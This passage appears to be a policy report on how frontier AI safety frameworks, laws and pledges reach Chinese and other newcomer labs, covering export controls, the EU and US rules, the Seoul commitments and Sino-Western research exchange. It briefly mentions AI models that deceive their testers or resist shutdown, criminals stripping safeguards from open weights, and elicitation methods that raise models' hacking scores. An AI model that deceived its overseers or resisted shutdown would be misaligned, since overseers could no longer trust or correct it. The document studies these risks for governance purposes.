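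A narrower draft followed on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. The controls would apply to deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not to foreigners' use of a model through its developer's interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since 16 October.

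China's proposed controls would ban the export of models that hold state secrets or do state work. A safety rule might restrict similar models, but for different reasons. Under the Chinese controls, a model that could help anyone build a weapon would be exempt if it had trained on ordinary data. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the revision as routine management of technology trade. On 29 October, AI Safety in China wrote in a headline that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

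The Chinese government can stop a release whenever it wants to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from its inaction so far that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since China already watches its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks they might reconsider after a cyberattack on Chinese systems or proof that a model could help create a pathogen. He also suggests that officials see an advantage in being about six months behind the United States, because the Americans should encounter any unforeseen danger from advanced AI first, leaving Beijing time to block the next release.

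That reasoning treats the capability lag as a substitute for a lab's own tests. It works only if American labs notice the danger and disclose it promptly, and if the lag stays long enough for a government to act. It wouldn't help with a danger specific to open weights, such as criminals removing the safeguards, because that danger would never show up in the closed American models.

Chinese experts have proposed a more systematic approach. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may sort open models into tiers of risk. Two legal scholars at Tongji University want a permanent centre to assess the models, with the strictest tier for highly capable ones that would be a serious threat if misused. Such a rule would be much closer to a frontier safety policy than the export catalogue is, because it would depend on what the model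 can do.

### Do European and American laws reach these labs?

Foreign law can also make the originating labs' practices compulsory elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. DeepSeek's MIT licence excludes no one, so the company would struggle to argue that it had kept its models out of Europe. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", even if their weights are released openly.

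A developer can show that it meets those duties by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code requires a safety and security framework before the model goes on the market, and it names four dangers: loss of control, serious cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The framework must define tiers of risk by capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when the developer's models might reach that tier. The developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Companies that don't sign the Code must prove in some other way that they comply.

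The American state laws resemble it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar framework requirement and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but doesn't take effect until 2027.

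All of these rules depend partly on computing power, which is a problem when the newcomers' speciality is doing more with less. The EU presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common estimate is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

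6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The base model on which DeepSeek built R1 used about a third of the training compute that sets the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's SB 53 gives regulators no such option, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba and ByteDance earn far more than that, but the Chinese startups probably didn't in the year before the law took effect.

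The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed part of the problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill brought it closer to California's law. A distillation clause would at least have addressed the labs that Anthropic accuses, although a prosecutor would first have to prove where the training data came from.

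Some replicating labs have accepted the European rules. Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and published a risk management framework that August. The Commission's first list of signatories, from the same month, did not include G42, Naver or any Chinese lab. This is the pattern one would expect if labs follow the authorities they can't avoid, since Mistral is a European company with European customers and xAI is based in California.

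There is no sign that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai has adopted a framework to satisfy any of the three laws. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still urging Chinese regulators to make frontier developers write frontier safety policies, which suggests the developers had not already written them to comply with EU law. The effort of writing a framework is a weak excuse for not having one, because in August 2025 the evaluation group METR (2025) put a template into the public domain, based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks for a company to fill in.

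Foreign law is harder to enforce against a lab that publishes its weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Fines are effective against companies that have European assets or customers they want to keep. Foreign law may therefore matter most for labs like Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, and least for a startup that publishes its weights and earns its money in China.

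### One word, two readings

Webster notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security". The word can refer to a model that resists shutdown, a stolen password or a threat to Communist Party rule. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists inherent *anquan* risks of AI that include both models that deceive their testers and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software.

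Zhang and colleagues find that TC260's framework, the European Code and the American state laws cover the same catastrophic risks. They argue that a frontier safety policy would fit into the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and monitoring. They also write that other jurisdictions are reaching these conclusions "independently". If so, the resemblance is weak evidence that safety practices spread from one lab to another, since governments facing the same technology may worry about the same things.

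China Media Project argues that the convergence is at least partly imagined. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge that some Western researchers took as evidence of shared concern about catastrophe. Ten of those companies also contributed to the standard that became GB/T 45654-2025. The group concludes that the companies probably understood "safety" the same way in both documents, with political security first. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

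The group also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The group asked too few questions to measure the pattern, but CAISI later found a similar one in Kimi K2 Thinking. The group used DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so the political training was in the weights. A user abroad who downloads such a model gets at least some of the safety work that Chinese law requires, but may get very little of the kind that Anthropic's policy describes.

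China Media Project wrote in 2025, before WG9 existed and before TC260 described models that deceive their testers. The leadership has since become more explicit too. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that he meant the same thing by it as foreign safety researchers do. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

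The convergence reading is now a stronger account of what Chinese officials worry about than it was, but China Media Project's reading still fits the evidence better on what they require from a lab before launch. A regulator could test for both kinds of *anquan*. Zhou's idea that countries might accept each other's results could work for a test of whether a model helps with a pathogen, but no American agency is likely to accept a passing result on a model's answers about Taiwan.

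## International and industry safety commitments

Voluntary pledges seem well suited to labs that foreign regulators can't reach, because companies can promise things that no law requires and can do so alongside competitors from countries with other laws. The two pledges that matter most for the replicating labs are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024.

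### The Seoul and Chinese texts

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists eight numbered commitments for the framework to cover. The Chinese pledge, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), has six commitments.

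| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training; consider outside evaluations | Have experts attack the model before each release or update; give priority to reasoning and to fields such as health care, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Say what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explain why, and check whether the model has reached it | Define "realistic" risk baselines |
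| Promise not to deploy | Neither develop nor deploy a model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| Transparency | Publish the framework and report on its implementation, except for sensitive details; share more with governments | Disclose safety measures and the model's capabilities, limits and risks |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
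| Open-source releases | No separate commitment | Take "appropriate" safety measures |

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) notes that some of the Chinese text is identical to the Seoul commitments and concludes that they probably inspired it directly. Most of the overlap is with the Seoul preamble, where companies affirm existing good practices such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, reporting what a model can and can't do, and using AI to help with society's greatest challenges. The Chinese companies did not adopt the thresholds or the promise not to deploy, which are in the numbered commitments. Their "realistic" baselines come closest, but each company chooses its own and has promised nothing about what happens if a model crosses one.

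Suppose a lab finds that its new model gives novices real help with making a pathogen, and that no safeguard would still work once the weights were released. A lab that signed the Seoul commitments and set its threshold at that point has promised to keep the weights private. One that signed only the Chinese pledge has promised to test the model, put someone in charge of safety, take "appropriate" measures and tell the public about the risks. It could publish the weights with a warning in the documentation and arguably still meet the pledge.

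Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI. The Chinese text is more thorough on data and infrastructure, and it mentions open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not treat separately. The Seoul security commitment covers only unreleased weights, so a lab doesn't break it by publishing them. But publishing is a form of deployment, so the promise not to deploy still applies.

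The Chinese text contains no such promise, which supports the doubts that *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) raises about treating the pledge as a sign of shared concern.

The pledge changed little in July 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, issued a new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. Companies now promise in the sixth to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. A new seventh commitment concerns international cooperation and wider access to AI.

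The December signatories had promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the closest they came to addressing loss of control. CnAISDA's revised *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) omits that phrase and still contains no threshold or promise not to deploy. It also does not name the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials as a risk, although Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which leads the initiative, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people do this.

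### Who signed

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 organisations that signed at Seoul. According to Singer, the organisers had approached others beforehand. Four more companies joined later: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

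Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI were also among the first signatories of the Chinese pledge, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. By July 2025 CAICT's website listed five more companies, none of them a leading model developer: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model as of December 2026, was not among the 22 signatories and had not signed at Seoul either.

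Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek supported the revision. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as conspicuously absent from the second round, while Concordia AI adds the five new signatories to the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both could be right if CAICT's website carried over the old signatures and DeepSeek never signed the new text.

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carry out the pledge, and its website summarises 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal much about any one company. CAICT also promised to use disclosure and testing to put the revised pledge into practice, which would help if it named the companies.

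### Who kept the Seoul promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a policy by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not. It notes that IBM only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The table counts neither as having published a policy.

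| Signatories | Published | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Originating labs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Other US companies | Amazon, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada, France, South Korea, UAE | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies by an American non-profit, found that two of the eight, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. In November 2025 the institute had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list contradicts that and the institute reversed it in the 2026 index. On the scale of adoption, Z.ai reached level 2 in Seoul at the same time as OpenAI and Google, but it had not reached level 3 more than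 two and a half years after Anthropic published its first policy.

Outsiders seem less likely to publish a policy, since all three originating labs did but only nine of the other 17 signatories did. Neither outsider status nor nationality fully explains who published, because outsiders from the same country differed. G42 published a policy but the Technology Innovation Institute, also based in the United Arab Emirates, did not, and Naver published one but Samsung, also South Korean, did not.

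The Chinese sample is also too small to show whether signatories there face a distinct obstacle to publishing a policy. None of the three published one, compared with three of the six signatories from Canada, France, South Korea and the UAE. If each Chinese signatory had the same 50% chance of publishing, there would still be a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) that none did.

G42's dependence on American companies may explain more. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and G42 needs American permission to buy the most advanced chips, so it had good reason to reassure the American government. Z.ai had less to gain, because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, a month before the deadline. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's prediction that organisations copy the practices of those they depend on.

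Open release may be another reason some signatories have not published safety policies. Of the six signatories on METR's list of non-publishers, all but Inflection are known for releasing model weights. A promise not to deploy restricts such a lab more, because releasing weights is irreversible. But Meta and NVIDIA also release weights, and both published policies.

Some of the companies may also have partial excuses. The Seoul text covers only frontier models, so IBM and Samsung could argue that they don't build any. Z.ai can't make that argument, because CAISI judged its GLM-5.2 to be only about six months behind American models. Mistral may have a framework that only regulators have seen, since it signed the European Code of Practice, under which companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. That would still not meet its Seoul commitment to publish one.

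### What the published policies contain

METR looked for nine common elements in the 12 policies, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same companies for SaferAI, a research organisation, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "may consider".

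| Company | METR's elements, out of 9 | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

G42's policy ranked third of the 12, ahead of Google DeepMind's. SaferAI helped G42 write it, so the exact rank deserves some scepticism, but METR also found all nine elements in it. The policy covers biological threats and cyberattacks but not loss of control. Naver's policy covers loss of control and includes conditions for halting deployment. However, METR found no measures in it to protect the weights and no capability thresholds, so it is hard to predict which test result would make Naver stop.

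The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The median was 18%, but Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. No company is best on every criterion, so a replicating lab could use published material alone to write a better policy than any originating lab has.

A good score shows only what a company has written down. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August 2025. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, citing a passage about quantitative limits that xAI "may utilize". This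 looks like an American case of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute reached a similar judgement about the policies. Its reviewers gave no company more than a B− for its framework, and criticised the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits and for leaving authority over decisions unclear.

### Agreements between governments

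The declarations from four international AI summits do not legally bind any lab. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Leading developers, as well as newcomers, were thus slow to keep voluntary promises.

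Governments came closer to setting a standard for labs at the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). China joined neither agreement. Shared thresholds would have made company frameworks easier to compare, but the Paris summit did not produce any.

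At the Paris summit, China signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions also launched CnAISDA there. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and it too left safety commitments voluntary. The summits' names reflect the change in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

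The United States and China also held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment attributes its failure to mismatched expectations, since the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but this agreement places no obligations on companies that train chatbots.

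Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), the Chinese announcement didn't specify what the dialogue would cover. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". If the two governments acted on that aim, open-weight labs could be hurt most, because anyone can download their models.

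Chinese experts were open to talks with the United States but had reservations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed exchanges on evaluation methods and incident reports. She also warned that security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, and that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Those projects could make both countries safer without changing what labs must do before releasing a model.

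Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. As the presidents' next summit approached, Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that there were few details about the dialogue. On 15 October, after the summit, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran an issue on what would come next for the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) blames fragmented bureaucracies and argues that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Even a successful deal would bind a lab only once one of the governments made it a domestic rule.

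China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, agreed to establish it, according to the Shanghai news outlet Sixth Tone. The aims announced in 2025 were to promote innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and coordinate governance. None of these aims requires a lab to test a model or hold one back. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Beijing and Washington are both preoccupied with who may have AI models and pay too little attention to what the models do.

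### Do pledges lead to rules?

Voluntary pledges can prepare the way for law, and the AIIA has done this before. On 31 May 2019 it released a draft pledge on self-discipline, which New America's *Translation* (2019) calls a possible starting point for Chinese efforts on AI. Singer writes that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in March 2022 and January 2023, 33 and 43 months after the draft. At the same pace, a rule based on the December 2024 pledge would arrive between September 2027 and July 2028, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that the pledge has failed.

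The main Seoul promise, to write a safety framework, is already law in some places. Within a year and a half of the pledge, the European Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both called for one. The pledge may not have caused either law, but a dozen companies had published frameworks by then, so it was hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

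Pledges can also take the place of rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry in 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Companies can revise voluntary promises that become inconvenient. The Seoul text allows this if they explain the change publicly, and the Future of Life Institute found that four leading American developers had since weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

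The record since 2019 suggests that pledges lay the groundwork for rules, but a rule modelled on a pledge is likely to share its gaps. A Chinese law based on the AIIA's text would require safety teams, testing and disclosure, and would not set a threshold at which a lab must withhold a model. Regulators would have to take thresholds from another source, such as the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Until China adopts a binding rule, Z.ai and MiniMax are under little legal pressure to publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul, because the European and Californian laws barely apply to them.

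## Exchange between researchers and safety institutes

Researchers can share ideas about AI safety without a law or a company pledge, by writing papers together, meeting at conferences and advising on the same reports. DiMaggio and Powell would expect such contact to make organisations more alike if the people involved have influence where the models are built. In China, the exchange has mostly reached professors and state-backed institutes, and it has had much less visible effect on the companies that train the leading models.

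### Papers, dialogues and forums

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

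The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, is one of the main conveners. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed the dialogues' Shanghai Consensus. According to an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, its first proposal was to require frontier models to pass safety evaluations before deployment, including some by third parties. The originating labs' policies have similar requirements, but the signatories can't commit any lab to the proposal.

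The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a common summary of the evidence. Three Chinese scientists helped oversee the first edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*).

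Many of the same people meet each July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In 2024, Concordia AI hosted a safety forum there with Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who now chairs TC260's AI safety working group. Yao told the main conference that year that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Bengio and Zhou spoke at the 2026 forum, where the topics included open weights and recursive self-improvement. Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time that year. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) quotes one leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

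The companies seemed less interested. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome. The labs largely did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions make safety worse, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. Chinese labs have an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is plausible. These findings come from conversations around one conference, so they may miss work that labs do quietly.

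### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The idea of a national safety institute spread to China partly through these contacts. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with a Chinese delegation present. In Singer and colleagues' account of what followed, comments by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark at a Beijing conference in June 2024 led several Chinese panellists to say they would welcome a Chinese institute. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups then put themselves forward, and websites appeared for a purported Chinese institute. In February 2025, a coalition launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit.

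Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), names eight founding institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
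- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

None of the eight is a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot. Singer and colleagues suggest that the last of them may have been included to represent industrial development. Safety comes before development in the English name but after it in the Chinese one.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, according to AI Frontiers, but CnAISDA's exact status is unclear, and it has no known power to compel labs.

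Some of its members do test models, and Graylin and colleagues consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable of them. But they found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also trains its own models, so a company might reasonably object to giving an unreleased model to a competitor.

CnAISDA's founding document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. Curbing their spread is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of ever more capable models. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and CnAISDA's best-known advocate, defended open models at the time of the launch. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

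Since then, CnAISDA has reissued the Chinese companies' safety pledge and held panels at the 2025 World AI Conference on topics such as technical verification and the risks of AI agents. In July 2026 it brought more than 70 people to a closed-door meeting in Shanghai, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and South Korea. The technical work still came from the member institutions. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

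Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. The form and vocabulary of a safety institute have spread most clearly, but the main function of the British and American institutes, testing companies' frontier models, has not. Singer and colleagues also think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. That would explain why CnAISDA has good diplomatic connections but no authority over Chinese labs.

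### China and the network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States chaired at first, left China out when it began, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). China does not appear to have joined since. In its July 2026 account, Tsinghua's institute says CnAISDA will strengthen cooperation with safety institutes around the world but does not mention membership of the network.

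Chinese testers are excluded from the network's joint exercises, in which institutes run the same tests and find out why their results differ, but they can still use the tools. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used AISI's Inspect software, which the network used in a pilot exercise. Singapore has also worked directly with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

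Working with BAAI is harder for Americans. In March 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to listed organisations. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers points out that the boundary is unclear for a technical subject like AI. A cautious American university might avoid even a joint paper on safety.

### The nuclear precedent

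Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped other nuclear powers, including rivals, make their arsenals safer. His best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised detonation of a weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Both countries stood to gain, because an unauthorised explosion could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite the case, add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

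The United States did not give China the same help in the 1990s. By then the locks were more complex and more closely tied to the design of the warhead, so a useful explanation would have revealed more. Ding argues that a government can share a simple safety method by describing it, but that sharing a complex one requires long contact between engineers and much more trust.

Civil nuclear work was easier to share. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that after relations opened in the 1970s, the United States and China cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. China, a latecomer, was "eager to learn". In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, although experts from both countries met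 at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. A method that reveals little is therefore easier to share, but politics can still end the cooperation.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, can make a model more useful as well as less harmful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Second, a government can keep the locks on its own weapons, but a lab that borrows a safeguard and then publishes its model's weights can't stop others from removing the safeguard.

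### Which methods rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI. For four areas of research, they ask whether working together on a safety method could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main risks of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Exposing details of chips or data-centre security; hidden flaws that let a partner fake compliance |
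| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Few technical risks, but a country may push for rules that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | Use of the same computers to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing models' cyberattack skills together | Revealing sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be the more promising areas, though they don't rule out the other two.

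**Computing power.** Suppose a lab says that a training run used no more than 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. An inspector finds that the lab has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that they ran for 25 days, or about 2.2 million seconds. The most they could have done is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

so the claim holds if the lab used no other chips. The inspector doesn't need to see the training data, the code or the weights, and learning how to check the total doesn't help anyone build a better model.

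An inspection could still reveal how the owner protects a data centre, and a partner who helped design the measuring device might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They compare the problem to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

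The method is safe to share partly because it reveals little, which also limits its value. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was only about a third of the European threshold. An inspector could confirm that figure and still not know whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

Methods for testing dangerous capabilities directly are more useful and riskier to share. To find the most a model can do, testers use better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts, a practice called elicitation. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks when asked plainly and 45 with a tester's special method. A rival lab that receives only the score learns how dangerous that model is, but one that receives the method may be able to make its own models better at hacking the same day.

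Something similar has already happened with the harmless-looking instruction to "think step by step." It greatly improved models' results on many tasks, and developers have since put it into the system prompts of some reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues add that the test itself could guide someone trying to build the dangerous capability, because it would measure their progress.

Keeping elicitation methods secret also carries a risk. In the example, a Chinese tester without the special method would report a score of 20 for a model that could reach 45. If the developer's threshold were 40, it would publish the weights in good faith, and anyone who knew or later discovered the method could use the model's full abilities. Sharing the software that runs a test, as AISI does with Inspect, avoids part of this dilemma because it makes results easier to compare without disclosing the best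 ways to elicit a model's abilities.

Incidents would probably be the easiest subject to agree on. The American and Chinese governments are working on an emergency channel for them, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Graylin and colleagues favour a shared vocabulary for incidents and cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union reached while expecting to remain adversaries.

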